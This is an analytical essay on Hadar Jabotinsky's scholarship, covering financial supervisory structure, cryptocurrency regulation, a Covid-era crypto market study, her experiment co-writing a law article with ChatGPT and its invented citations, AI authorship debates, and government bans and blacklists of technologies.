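# Hadar Jabotinsky on regulating finance and artificial intelligence

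## Financial supervision and cryptocurrencies, up to 2023

Hadar Yoana Jabotinsky is an Israeli scholar of law and economics, a field that judges legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. She first studied the supervision of banks and markets, then cryptocurrencies, and later generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. In most of her early work, she asks which authority should supervise which part of the financial system and what it needs to know to do so.

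Before her doctorate, Jabotinsky worked at three banks, according to an undated Hebrew University biography. She was chief legal advisor, board secretary and compliance officer at Euro-Trade Bank, head of the regulation section at Bank Leumi, and legal advisor and compliance officer at HSBC's Israeli branch. She then took the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, studying in Hamburg, Bologna and Rotterdam. She signed a 2016 paper from the Hebrew University's law school, and between 2019 and 2021 she is listed as a Cegla Visiting Research Fellow at Tel Aviv University. By February 2023 she listed only a fellowship at the Hadar Jabotinsky Center for Interdisciplinary Research of Financial Markets, Crises, and Technology. Jabotinsky (2018), in *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*, a short post for an Oxford law faculty blog, describes the centre as a collaboration with Tel Aviv University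 Law School.

### Who should supervise finance

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads and damages the whole financial system. It arises because a bank deciding how much risk to take considers its own possible losses but not those its failure would cause elsewhere. Economists call costs that fall on people outside a transaction externalities. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Structure of Financial Supervision*, Jabotinsky (2015) counts preventing systemic risk among the most important jobs of financial regulation. She starts by asking why the many countries that rebuilt their supervisory authorities after the crisis of 2007 to 2009 did not move towards any one model, and whether one model works better than the rest.

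She takes her classification from a 2008 report by the Group of Thirty, a body of central bankers, financiers and economists. Under the institutional approach, which she finds in Israel and Mexico, a firm's legal status determines its supervisor, so the bank supervisor oversees a bank even if it also sells insurance and investment products. Under the functional approach (France, Italy, Spain), each line of business has its own supervisor, so the same bank answers to several. The consolidated approach puts everything under one authority, as Germany, Japan, Canada and Switzerland did when she wrote. The "twin peaks" approach of Australia, the Netherlands and, after the crisis, the United Kingdom has one authority guard against systemic risk and another police how firms treat their customers, with stability taking priority if the two aims conflict.

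In practice, supervisory systems are less tidy. In Israel, investment advisers usually work in banks, but the securities authority regulates them. Jabotinsky surveyed 15 jurisdictions and found many hybrids.

The case for a single authority grew stronger as financial conglomerates spread. When one group does banking, insurance and securities trading, separate supervisors can leave gaps, duplicate each other's rules or let the firm seek out the most lenient supervisor. A merged authority can oversee the whole group and may cost taxpayers less. Jabotinsky replies that a single authority can also make mistakes, with no other supervisor to notice them, and that industry lobbyists then have only one agency to persuade. She adds that consolidation did not visibly help in the crisis, since Britain, with one supervisor, was no more resistant than the United States, which had several. This is limited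 evidence, because it compares two countries on one measure, debt relative to GDP, and her source is an article in an undergraduate research journal.

Jabotinsky uses three analytical tools, which do not all lead to the same conclusion. In the game theory chapter, she considers two authorities with overlapping mandates, whose leaders care about their own standing. If a new rule would earn them credit, both issue one, and the market gets two overlapping sets of requirements. If the rule might earn them blame, each has reason to leave it to the other, and possibly neither acts. This counts against fragmentation, though Jabotinsky calls the chapter inconclusive on which structure is best.

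Jabotinsky prefers smaller, separate financial authorities to one large merged authority, mainly because of how information reaches decision-makers. A supervisor can stop a crisis only if someone has noticed the trouble and told the person who decides. In a large merged authority, reports lose detail as they pass through layers of management, and the organisation itself is rigid. Separate authorities do better, provided that they talk to one another. She criticises the EU for placing its financial authorities in different countries, which makes informal meetings between their staff less likely, and recommends housing them in one compound or, if politics forbids that, rotating them. For worldwide rules, she draws on the economics of networks and prefers common standards to binding law because standards leave countries room to differ.

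Jabotinsky concludes that separate authorities are preferable in most cases, but that a consolidated one is better where two authorities must cooperate closely. This exception is large, because she also says that modern crises cross markets, products and borders and call for a quick, coordinated response. Close cooperation is therefore essential in crises, when structure matters most. Her conclusion also rests on little data. She describes 15 jurisdictions but does not use them to test it, and she picked some of them partly because she could read the documents. A larger comparison that she cites, by Barth and colleagues in 2002, covered more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries and found little evidence that consolidation affects how banks perform. Structure may matter less than supporters of either model suppose.

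*The Federal Structure Of Financial Supervision* (2016), which a Stanford law journal published the following year, applies her information argument to the United States. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, had called for abolishing one of the three main federal bank regulators and merging the two that oversee markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Jabotinsky objects that such debates overlook operations. Economists argue about self-interested regulators and about capture, where an industry gets its supervisor to serve the industry's interests, but they seldom ask how a bank's quarterly report gets from the desk that receives it to the official who could act on it. If the information arrives late or incomplete, the response will be poor however supervision is organised.

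In a smaller study from the same period, *Moral language in the Basel Accords*, Sagi and Jabotinsky (2016) examined the international standards for bank regulation, which readers usually take for neutral technical documents. Using corpus statistics, which measure patterns in how texts use words, they report elements of moral language in the Accords. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a cognitive science conference, and its co-author Eyal Sagi worked at the University of St. Francis in Illinois. The finding is about vocabulary, so it does not show whether a moral conviction ever changed a particular rule.

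### Currency or disguised security

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can hold and trade without a bank or clearing house. Some work as money, while others give the holder something closer to a share in a business. This variety is a problem for supervisors who divide finance into categories, because the category determines both the rules and the authority in charge. In the United States, anyone who offers a token to the public must register the offering with the SEC only if the token is a security and no exemption applies.

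In *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*, Jabotinsky (2020) proposes first determining whether a token is really a currency or a security disguised as one. If it is a security, ordinary securities regulation applies, which the SEC enforces in the United States. If it is not, anti-fraud rules should protect buyers, and lawmakers should add nothing further until the token starts to increase systemic risk in the general financial system. Her position is moderate compared with that of some governments, which were simply prohibiting the sale of new tokens when she posted a first version of the article in February 2018. Jabotinsky acknowledges the support of the Israeli National Cyber Directorate.

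American law already has a test for telling the two kinds apart, which the Supreme Court set out in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. An unfamiliar instrument counts as an "investment contract", and so as a security, if it involves an investment of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profits that come solely from the efforts of others. Later courts relaxed the word "solely" and asked whether the managers' efforts were undeniably the significant ones. A coin whose value depends on what its promoters do therefore counts as a security.

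Jabotinsky applied the test to Libra, Facebook's planned global coin, in *Facebook's Libra Heightens Debate Over the Regulation of Cryptocurrencies* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). People would be able to send Libra to each other, or spend it, at almost no cost. Buyers would put in money, which meets the first element, and the Libra Association, the body behind the coin, is the common enterprise. For profits from the efforts of others, she points to Facebook's plan to market and distribute Libra through WhatsApp, Messenger and a wallet called Calibra. She adds that the association's members would set the reserve ratio, which affects the coin's value. She concludes that Libra seems to be an investment contract and that the association would do well to issue it under US securities law.

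The last step is the weak one. Facebook's marketing could make Libra popular, but a holder profits only if the price rises, and Jabotinsky herself says the idea was to make Libra more like ordinary money. Someone who buys a coin to pay a friend expects to get back roughly what they paid. Control over the reserve shows that holders depend on other people's decisions, but not that they expect a profit.

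Lawmakers have since taken a different approach to coins of this type, called stablecoins because issuers tie their value to ordinary currencies or other assets. The EU adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, MiCA, in 2023. Jabotinsky examined the draft with Roee Sarel, a law and economics scholar at the University of Hamburg, in *How Crisis Affects Crypto* (2023). The draft required issuers of "asset-referenced tokens" to get approval from a national authority and publish a white paper explaining holders' rights. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 excludes licensed issuers' payment stablecoins from the definition of a security. A coin like Libra would thus probably fall under special rules in the EU, and a single-currency version could escape securities law in the United States as well.

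MiCA matches her wider scheme more closely, though only in part. Tokens that qualify as financial instruments remain subject to existing securities law, as she wanted, but MiCA imposes much more than anti-fraud rules on many other tokens.

### Crypto markets in the first weeks of the coronavirus

Jabotinsky would hold back further regulation until a token raises systemic risk, so regulators would need a way to tell when one does. The study with Sarel looks for evidence in the crypto market's first major crisis. Before 2020, many investors regarded cryptocurrencies as a safe haven, an asset that holds up when shares fall. If they were wrong, investors fleeing a fall in share prices would move their money into a market that was about to fall too, and their selling would deepen the fall in shares.

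The two authors took the 100 largest tokens and followed them daily from 1 January to 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They stopped there to keep the later government responses out of the picture. Prices and trading volumes came from the website CoinMarketCap, and they collected case and death counts by hand from graphs on the website Worldometer. In its fuller form their regression is:

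market value of token *i* on day *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*₁ × (new cases) + *b*₂ × (existing cases) + *b*₃ × (existing cases)² + controls + error

Each token has its own constant *a*ᵢ, which accounts for permanent differences between tokens such as bitcoin and ether. The controls are the S&P 500 index of American shares, the dollar's exchange rates with the euro and the yuan, the gold price and the day of the week. A negative *b*₃ means that value first rises with the case count, then falls as the count increases further.

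Each new case was associated with a rise of $26,170 to $59,330 in a token's market value, depending on the specification, though the body of the article gives the lower figure as about $32,000. Each new death was associated with a rise of $1.68 million to $2.66 million. Jabotinsky and Sarel find the stronger response to deaths odd, because one more death may reflect only the patient's age or health, and they take it as a hint that investors were not fully rational.

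At that figure per case, the roughly 2,500 new cases recorded worldwide on an average day after 21 January correspond to a rise of $6.6 billion to $15 billion across the hundred tokens, or 2.5 to 6 per cent of their combined value. But the market followed an upside-down U as cases increased. Money flowed in until the world had about 50,000 cases, then flowed out, and it did not return when the virus began spreading faster again in early March.

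The study covers ten weeks and has 7,100 observations, but all hundred tokens faced the same worldwide case count on any given day, so in effect there are only 71 separate readings. The authors cluster their standard errors by token, which does not correct for this. Cumulative cases also never fall, so any market that peaked in February would show the same inverted U against them, even if the virus had no effect on it. With all the controls included, the inverted U falls short of conventional significance for market value, although it remains significant for trading volume. Crypto prices clearly rose and then crashed, but it is much less certain that the case count drove them.

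The comparison with shares matters more for systemic risk. Crypto trading rose when the S&P 500 fell, while the value of tokens moved in the same direction as the index. Jabotinsky and Sarel interpret this as investors leaving shares for an asset that was also falling. However, the finding about value depends on one specification. When deaths replace cases in the regression, the sign reverses and the result is not significant. Jabotinsky and Sarel call for caution and further research on this point.

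They offer several possible explanations for the rise and fall, without settling on one, and suggest a different remedy for each. Large holders, or "whales", may have talked up the price and then sold to less informed buyers, in which case disclosure would help, and a public register of reliable tokens might too. Criminals may have been moving money, which would call for enforcement. The explanation they consider most fundamental is an externality, in which traders ignored how their switching affected the stability of the wider system. To address this, they consider halting trading or requiring big crypto exchanges to hold extra loss-absorbing capital, as the Basel rules do for systemically important banks.

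Halts are hard to impose on a network that nobody can switch off, and they are also hard to time. Jabotinsky and Sarel (2021), in *How the Covid-19 Pandemic Affected the Cryptocurrency Market*, had already warned that a measure which helps at first "may be pointless (or harmful) later". A regulator who froze crypto after investors had begun returning to shares would destroy value without any benefit.

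They also suggest one policy for all tokens, including stablecoins, because most tokens behaved alike. Their appendix only weakly supports this. Of the six stablecoins they plot, some follow the upside-down U, others follow an upright U, and the rest are closer to a straight line.

To combat crime, Jabotinsky and the legal scholar Michal Lavi argued in *Speak Out* (2022) for a duty to identify cryptocurrency users. Their *NFT for Eternity* (2023) is about unique digital tokens that can record speech, including defamation, on a ledger from which nobody can delete it.

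By 2023, American agencies were dividing crypto regulation by type of token. The SEC took securities, the CFTC took "utility tokens" that give access to a product or service, and the Federal Reserve was interested in stablecoins. This is another example of the functional approach. In *Globalize Me*, Sarel, Jabotinsky and Israel Klein explain the competition between agencies as a tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource because each ignores the harm to the others. The resource here is credit for regulating crypto. It is limited and no agency can exclude the others, so each rushes to issue its own rules. The result is the overlapping regulation Jabotinsky discussed in her dissertation, but with more regulators involved.

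In their 2023 article, Jabotinsky and Sarel tentatively favour a single scheme for all tokens under one regulator, who could also build up the expertise that public officials lack. Jabotinsky had argued for separate authorities in her dissertation, but her exception for cases that demand close cooperation can cover the change. The single scheme is harder to reconcile with her 2020 article. She and Sarel favour it because tokens blur the old categories, but the 2020 proposal depends on telling a currency from a security. If agencies cannot use that distinction to divide their work, issuers and courts will have trouble drawing it too.

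## Writing a law article with ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later, Jabotinsky and Roee Sarel, her co-author on the crypto studies, tried to write an academic article with it. *Co-Authoring with an AI?*, published in the Arizona State Law Journal in May 2024, includes the exchange in an appendix and uses it to examine how much of an article a scholar may leave to a machine.

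ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The free version of December 2022 could not search the web, and its training data stopped at the end of 2021.

### Two conversations

On 7 December 2022, Jabotinsky and Sarel gave ChatGPT twelve prompts on the ethics of AI. They first asked what AI is and which ethical dilemmas it raises, with examples from policing, scholarship and autonomous driving. They then asked about existing policy measures, the arguments for and against them, and recommendations for new ones. Finally, they had ChatGPT write a conclusion, a 200-word abstract and an introduction. They asked for academic references in half the prompts.

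Jabotinsky and Sarel found the answers relevant. Asked why current policies might fail, for example, ChatGPT replied that the measures "are voluntary and do not have the force of law", so developers might ignore them. The point is sensible, and ChatGPT cited "Floridi and Cowls, 2019" for it. That article exists but does not support the claim. ChatGPT then said that rules for particular industries may be inadequate or hard to enforce, citing "Bowles, 2019", which Jabotinsky and Sarel could not find.

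Researchers call it hallucination when a language model presents a false statement or an invented source as real. ChatGPT cited ten different works, and the footnotes to the appendix allow a rough count of the errors. Jabotinsky and Sarel could not find three of the works, one had the wrong year, and two were real but were cited at least once for claims they do not contain. That leaves four, and one of those may not support its claim either. Jabotinsky and Sarel accept Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess as support for a sentence that lists machine learning, robotics and expert systems as examples of AI.

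Such references are dangerous because they look right. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine for bad faith. Jabotinsky and Sarel warn that a careless scholar could make the same mistake, and that law review editors will have to spend more time looking for fake citations.

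On 22 February 2023 Jabotinsky and Sarel tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's version of ChatGPT with a connection to the web. Bing supplied real sources with working links, some of them only days old. They had again asked for academic references, but nearly all the sources were blog posts or official documents. The dilemmas Bing listed were also less relevant to the question than ChatGPT's. One was the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes uncontrollable, which Jabotinsky and Sarel doubt is an ethical dilemma. They conclude that there is a trade-off between ChatGPT, which was more to the point but invented sources, and Bing, whose sources were accurate but less relevant.

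Neither chatbot mentioned the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed as binding law in April 2021. Both cited the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines instead, so a reader relying on them would have thought that the EU had only voluntary principles. Jabotinsky and Sarel link ChatGPT's omission to its old training data. That would explain why it left out the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which came out in 2022, but the AI Act proposal was already eight months old when the data ended, and Bing missed it despite having access to the web.

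Jabotinsky and Sarel ran each conversation once, which can show that a failure happens but not how often. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce different references the next time. Jabotinsky and Sarel were also the only judges of relevance, and they compared twelve prompts to ChatGPT with the two prompts to Bing that they print, though the two chatbots were tested eleven weeks apart. They call the comparison a snapshot and decline to say which chatbot is better. Their trade-off still reads like a general property of the two products, which this evidence can't support.

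Whether ChatGPT invents sources also depends on the prompt. Jabotinsky and Sarel cite a study by Jonathan Choi and colleagues in which ChatGPT took law exams and mostly did not hallucinate. Those researchers had told it not to fabricate cases and had supplied the cases to use where a question required it. Jabotinsky and Sarel did neither, and they asked for references from a program that could not look any up. However, The Publication Plan's *ChatGPT the newest author of scientific research* (2023) describes a carefully planned study by Kishony and Ifargan in which ChatGPT generated fake citations even though it had access to published work.

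Jabotinsky and Sarel also asked ChatGPT about its weaknesses as an academic author. It listed five, including a lack of specialist knowledge and a risk of plagiarism. They agreed with the list, but it omitted invented references, the most serious fault they had found. A chatbot produces its self-assessment in the same way as its other answers, so the assessment is not an independent check on them.

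### Assistance or delegation

Jabotinsky and Sarel think ChatGPT poses a sharper problem for law than for the natural sciences, because a legal scholar's contribution is usually the argument itself rather than an experiment that the article reports. If ChatGPT can produce arguments on request, it is unclear what the author adds.

They answer that the scholar's role may change from searching and formulating to asking the right questions and judging the answers. If ChatGPT returns ten arguments and nine are old, only someone who knows the literature can pick out the new one. They accept that this may take less creative effort than inventing an argument, but say it could still count as a contribution.

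They distinguish delegation from assistance by how the author uses the tool. Telling an AI to "write an article" delegates the whole process. Guiding it with detailed questions is assistance, because it helps authors organise thoughts they already have. They admit that the distinction is hard to draw clearly, and add that an article without any independent thought from a researcher is purely AI-made.

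Their own experiment is hard to judge by this rule. They guided ChatGPT step by step, which looks like assistance, but a prompt such as "provide counter-arguments" would fit almost any policy. Every argument in the resulting draft came from the machine, so they were not organising thoughts they already had. They ask whether they or the AI would be the author if the article consisted only of the conversation, but never quite answer.

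A later result in mathematics casts more doubt on the idea that asking the right question is what counts. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked a colleague, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem and the AI model Fable for working on it during a football match. If the scholar's contribution is asking the right question, Mathew has a better claim to the result than Alpöge, and whoever first posed the conjecture has a better claim than either. Few mathematicians would assign credit that way, because asking about an already famous problem adds almost nothing.

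The need for people to judge the answers holds up better, at least in law. Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before. No such program exists for legal arguments, so someone still has to know the cases. That person will also notice that the source cited as "Bowles, 2019" does not exist.

"Independent thought" is harder to apply, because only the author can observe it. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that scholars who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own and may be unable to tell whether they are. If so, even an honest author could misclassify an article.

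### What publishers allowed

Several papers credited ChatGPT as a co-author within weeks of its release. The large publishers quickly banned this, reasoning that a program cannot take responsibility for what it produces. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic publishers are missing the point on ChatGPT* (2023) complained that several of them had focused on this obscure issue and neglected the many other ways researchers were using the tool. The publishers' rules for those other uses differed, and Jabotinsky and Sarel compare them.

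*Science* had the strictest policy. As of July 2023, it forbade AI-generated text and images unless the editors gave explicit permission, and treated violations as scientific misconduct. Jabotinsky and Sarel doubt that editors could enforce this. Detection software is unreliable, so dishonest authors would go undetected while some innocent ones lost their reputations. The policy also did not define AI, so it was unclear whether even spell-checkers were allowed. They also see a problem with when authors would request permission. If authors ask at submission, editors must vet manuscripts they may never publish, and if they ask after peer review, a refusal wastes the reviewers' work.

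The *Nature* journals allowed AI but told authors to document its use, normally in the methods section. Jabotinsky and Sarel prefer this to a ban, but point out that *Nature* did not explain what to write. An author might use ChatGPT for one sentence of the introduction, a spelling check and two legal arguments. Jabotinsky and Sarel fear that without guidance, authors will just write that "ChatGPT was used".

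Their own article has this problem. In a note on the first page, they say they generated the appendix texts partly with ChatGPT and then edited the language "to their own liking", but elsewhere they promise ChatGPT's answers in full. Readers cannot tell whether they changed the transcript, which is the evidence for the experiment.

Elsevier let authors use generative AI only to improve readability and language, and required them to name the tool and their reason for using it in a standard statement. Spelling checkers and reference managers were exempt. Jabotinsky and Sarel ask why disclosure matters if the use is only technical, and would keep the detailed statement but also allow substantive uses. Elsevier had a fair reason to require disclosure even for technical uses, since rewording can change the meaning of a sentence and, as Elsevier warned in its policy, AI can produce incorrect text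 that sounds authoritative. Jabotinsky and Sarel do praise Elsevier for forbidding editors and reviewers to assess manuscripts with AI.

Jabotinsky and Sarel then checked the submission guidelines of twenty leading American law reviews and found no mention of AI. Authors can send the same article to hundreds of these journals at once, and the student editors may receive over a thousand submissions in a cycle. A dishonest author could generate dozens of articles and hope that one gets through, while an overworked editor could use ChatGPT for the first screening. Jabotinsky and Sarel do not allege that either was happening. They suggest that law reviews agree on common practices, without saying what these should be, so that authors cannot shop around for the most lenient journal. Jabotinsky had made a similar point about banks and their supervisors in her dissertation.

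*Science* dropped its ban in November 2023, six months before their criticism of it appeared in print, and asked authors to disclose their use of AI instead. The rule against AI authors has lasted longer. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals. The committee opposes listing AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

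Disclosure has become common in mathematics, where AI is now used for much more than editing prose. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures count only disclosed use, so the rise may partly reflect a greater willingness to disclose.

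The complaint about vague statements has also persisted. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. His own statement names the model and lists his uses of it, including finding examples, searching for legal precedent and recalling words he knew only by their definition. It is two sentences long, which suggests that the detail Jabotinsky and Sarel found missing at *Nature* is not hard to supply.

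### Credit, ownership and responsibility

In *Can ChatGPT and the Like Be Your Co-Authors?*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2023) discuss both who should get credit for text written with ChatGPT and who owns it. A journal's refusal to list ChatGPT as an author leaves the question of ownership open. US copyright law grants no rights to algorithms, but they point out that legislators wrote it without AI in mind.

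They would start with the chatbot's terms of service, a contract in which the company can waive any rights it may have. If the terms do not mention authorship, they argue, it is time to discuss giving rights to the AI or to the company that designed it. They consider separate legal personhood for algorithms. They would recognize any such rights only where the chatbot was more than an assisting tool. Even if the AI is not a co-author, they want the law to require disclosure of its help. They argue that this requirement is compatible with the First Amendment's free speech protections because it improves the "marketplace of ideas".

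The proposal on rights covers fewer cases than it seems to. OpenAI's terms in 2023 already assigned its rights in ChatGPT's output to the user, so the question hardly arose for that chatbot. Copyright also exists largely to encourage people to create, so there is little reason to give it to an algorithm. Jabotinsky and Lavi draw on John Locke's theory that labour creates property. Locke is also So Yeon Kim's starting point, but Kim defends a human-centred account of authorship, in an article that Legal Theory Blog presents in *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026).

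Naming the company is more promising, because a company can sign contracts and answer in court. OpenAI has done this in mathematics. Its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as author. Anthropic has gone further and named its model Claude. In physics, a preprint of February 2026 listed an OpenAI manager "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

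Many mathematicians reject this. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, holds that results belong to specific authors who take credit and responsibility for them. But according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI that produces a valid proof should sometimes get the credit. The blog defends the declaration's position as a political choice, not as a consequence of what the word "author" means.

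The dispute came to a head over the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the computer-checked proof, or even to understand it.

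This objection separates bearing the consequences of a text from understanding it, which publishers had treated as one thing in 2023. The lawyer in *Mata* bore the consequences of a text he had neither written nor understood, and a company can do the same for a proof. But readers also want an author who can explain and defend the work, and a corporate name does not give them one. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defines the author as the person who can answer for a text, however much of it a machine produced. That is a better test of authorship than who asked the questions. Applying it would also have exposed the invented references, since nobody can answer for a source that does not exist.

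Computational Complexity accepts OpenAI as the author of the Erdős paper because the company used an internal model, but it treats a model as a tool once it is public, even if an outsider solves an open problem with a single prompt. The same proof could then have a corporate author before the model's release and a human author afterwards, although the machine did the same work. Jabotinsky and Lavi's condition that the AI must be more than an assisting tool would give the same answer in both cases, because it depends on what the machine contributed.

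## Bans and blacklists as regulatory tools, 2024

In 2023 *Science*, a private publisher, forbade its authors to use AI-generated text, and governments were making similar decisions for whole countries. In *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (2024), Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College in New York, and Jabotinsky examine two of the tools governments used, the ban and the blacklist, and ask why they often fail to produce the behaviour regulators want. Their examples range from ChatGPT and cryptocurrencies to spyware and tax havens.

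### Two tools and two reasons to use them

A ban forbids a technology or a use of it. Governments usually impose one through legislation or an executive order, often in response to an event such as a health crisis. A blacklist names people, firms or countries that an authority considers untrustworthy, and restricts or discourages dealings with them. According to Packin and Jabotinsky, people confuse the two because a blacklisted firm is typically banned from something.

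Their examples are hard to sort into bans and blacklists. They describe blacklisting as typically a "non-legal action", yet after the US Treasury listed the crypto service Tornado Cash, Americans could not legally use it. They call Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT a ban, but it is closer to their description of a blacklisting because it came from a regulator, concerned one company and was based on breaches of data protection law.

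Packin and Jabotinsky distinguish two grounds for listing. The first is breach of the law, such as money laundering, fraud or human rights violations. They think a listing may be desirable in these cases but is not enough, and that authorities should also punish the individuals responsible. The second is conduct that officials consider unethical or economically undesirable, even if it is legal. In these cases, they want regulators to focus on making their expectations clear.

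Packin and Jabotinsky's main example of the second ground is TikTok, which the first Trump administration tried to ban in 2020, citing national security. A federal court called the attempt "arbitrary and capricious". That phrase describes the government's decision, but they take it to mean that the courts saw TikTok's conduct as legitimate. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. So a government can move a company from the second ground to the first by changing the law, and under Packin and Jabotinsky's scheme it would then owe the company less warning.

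### How a listing works

A government cannot order a foreign firm to change its conduct, but it can blacklist the firm and stop domestic banks and companies from dealing with it. Packin and Jabotinsky, following the political scientist Jason Sharman, say that some firms behave well because they fear being blacklisted, and others comply after being listed because they want to get off the list.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, restricting their access to American technology. Packin and Jabotinsky are less interested in this explicit sanction than in implicit ones, the consequences that no authority formally imposes. Banks, insurers and law firms may turn away a blacklisted client to protect their own reputations. Investors may confuse this blacklist with others and assume that NSO had laundered money. Suspicion can also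 spread to similar firms, and Israeli officials worried that the US would target the country's whole offensive cyber industry.

The third implicit sanction concerns credit. Packin and Jabotinsky say that after the listing, NSO's credit rating fell two notches as its risk of breaching its debt agreements grew. However, according to a news report cited in their footnotes, Moody's had announced a downgrade in June 2021, five months before the listing. NSO was already in financial trouble, so it is unclear how much of the damage the blacklist caused.

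Blacklists can affect individuals more personally. For example, airlines are not allowed to carry people on the US no-fly list. Some agencies also build risk profiles from personal data, which may flag people for things they could not have avoided. Listing people on that basis burdens them without deterring anyone.

Countries can be blacklisted too. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded to fight money laundering, blacklisted several jurisdictions. A month later the US Treasury's financial crimes unit issued warnings about four of them, including the Cayman Islands and Liechtenstein, and withdrew the warnings only after they began to comply. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took a similar approach to tax havens. Thirty-one jurisdictions promised more transparency by 2002. The OECD blacklisted the seven that refused, and removed all of them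 after they later made the same promise.

Packin and Jabotinsky treat this as proof that blacklists work. It is decent evidence that countries dislike being on them, but countries may not keep their promises of transparency, and there is no comparison with countries that faced no such threat. They also argue that a shared list gets stronger as more countries adopt it, because firms then have fewer lenient places to move to. Here they draw on Jabotinsky's argument, in a then forthcoming article on international crypto regulation, that one country's decision to join a set of rules changes the value of those rules to the others.

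### When a penalty deters

Packin and Jabotinsky base their account of deterrence on a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. In his model, a rational offender breaks the law if

*b* > *p* × *c*

where *b* is the benefit, *p* the probability of being caught and *c* the cost of the punishment.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a firm gains 10 million from a breach and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined 30 million. The expected fine is 6 million, so the breach is profitable. If getting caught also costs the firm 25 million in lost credit and business, the expected cost rises to 20 per cent of 55 million, or 11 million, and the breach is no longer profitable. But if the chance of getting caught falls from 20 per cent to below about 18 per cent, the breach becomes profitable again.

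A fine of 55 million would deter the firm just as well. It moves money from the firm to the state, while lost sales also hurt customers who wanted the product. The regulator can set a fine to match the offence, but it can't control how the market reacts to a blacklisting, which might cost a dominant firm almost nothing and bankrupt a small one. Blacklists therefore make most sense where an authority can't collect a large enough fine, for instance because the firm is abroad.

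Packin and Jabotinsky give most space to the objection that businesses treat penalties as a cost of doing business. JPMorgan accepted a $200 million fine in 2021 because its staff had used messaging apps for bank business, and Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. Packin and Jabotinsky suspect that AI companies made a similar calculation when they trained models on copyrighted work, and call it so far "a financially sound bet". Anthropic's later settlement is consistent with this. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, less than 1 per cent of its valuation at the time. The comparison is suggestive at best, since nobody knows how much of the valuation came from the books.

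This objection applies to fines that are too small or too rare. Packin and Jabotinsky raise it against blacklists and bans, but being blacklisted adds costs that are hard to budget for, so the objection partly supports using a blacklist.

Packin and Jabotinsky also propose punishing individuals. They cite a 1996 study by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson, who argue that people inside companies weigh the risks to themselves as well as to the firm. A manager may get a bonus for a profitable breach while the shareholders pay the fine. A personal penalty increases the manager's own risk, which a corporate fine may leave unchanged.

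### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

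Packin and Jabotinsky describe Italy's action against ChatGPT as an attempt at a total ban, which the government then lifted. It looks more like successful bargaining than the retreat this description suggests, because the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave OpenAI a list of conditions and OpenAI met enough of them to return. It is less clear whether the changes did much for privacy, since users can easily get past an age check that relies on their word.

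In December 2024, after the article came out, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, and announced an appeal. By that measure the fine was large, but OpenAI had used the data to build a product it sold worldwide. The order had changed the company's behaviour in four weeks, while the fine took almost 21 months. This supports Packin and Jabotinsky's doubts about fines but weakens their case against bans.

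A temporary ban seems to work best when it is aimed at a company that can fix a specific fault. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, fearing that pupils would cheat, but it set no conditions for OpenAI to meet, and pupils could still use the chatbot at home. The department dropped the ban in May, and the schools chancellor, David Banks, blamed "knee-jerk fear" for the original decision.

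### Tornado Cash after *Van Loon*

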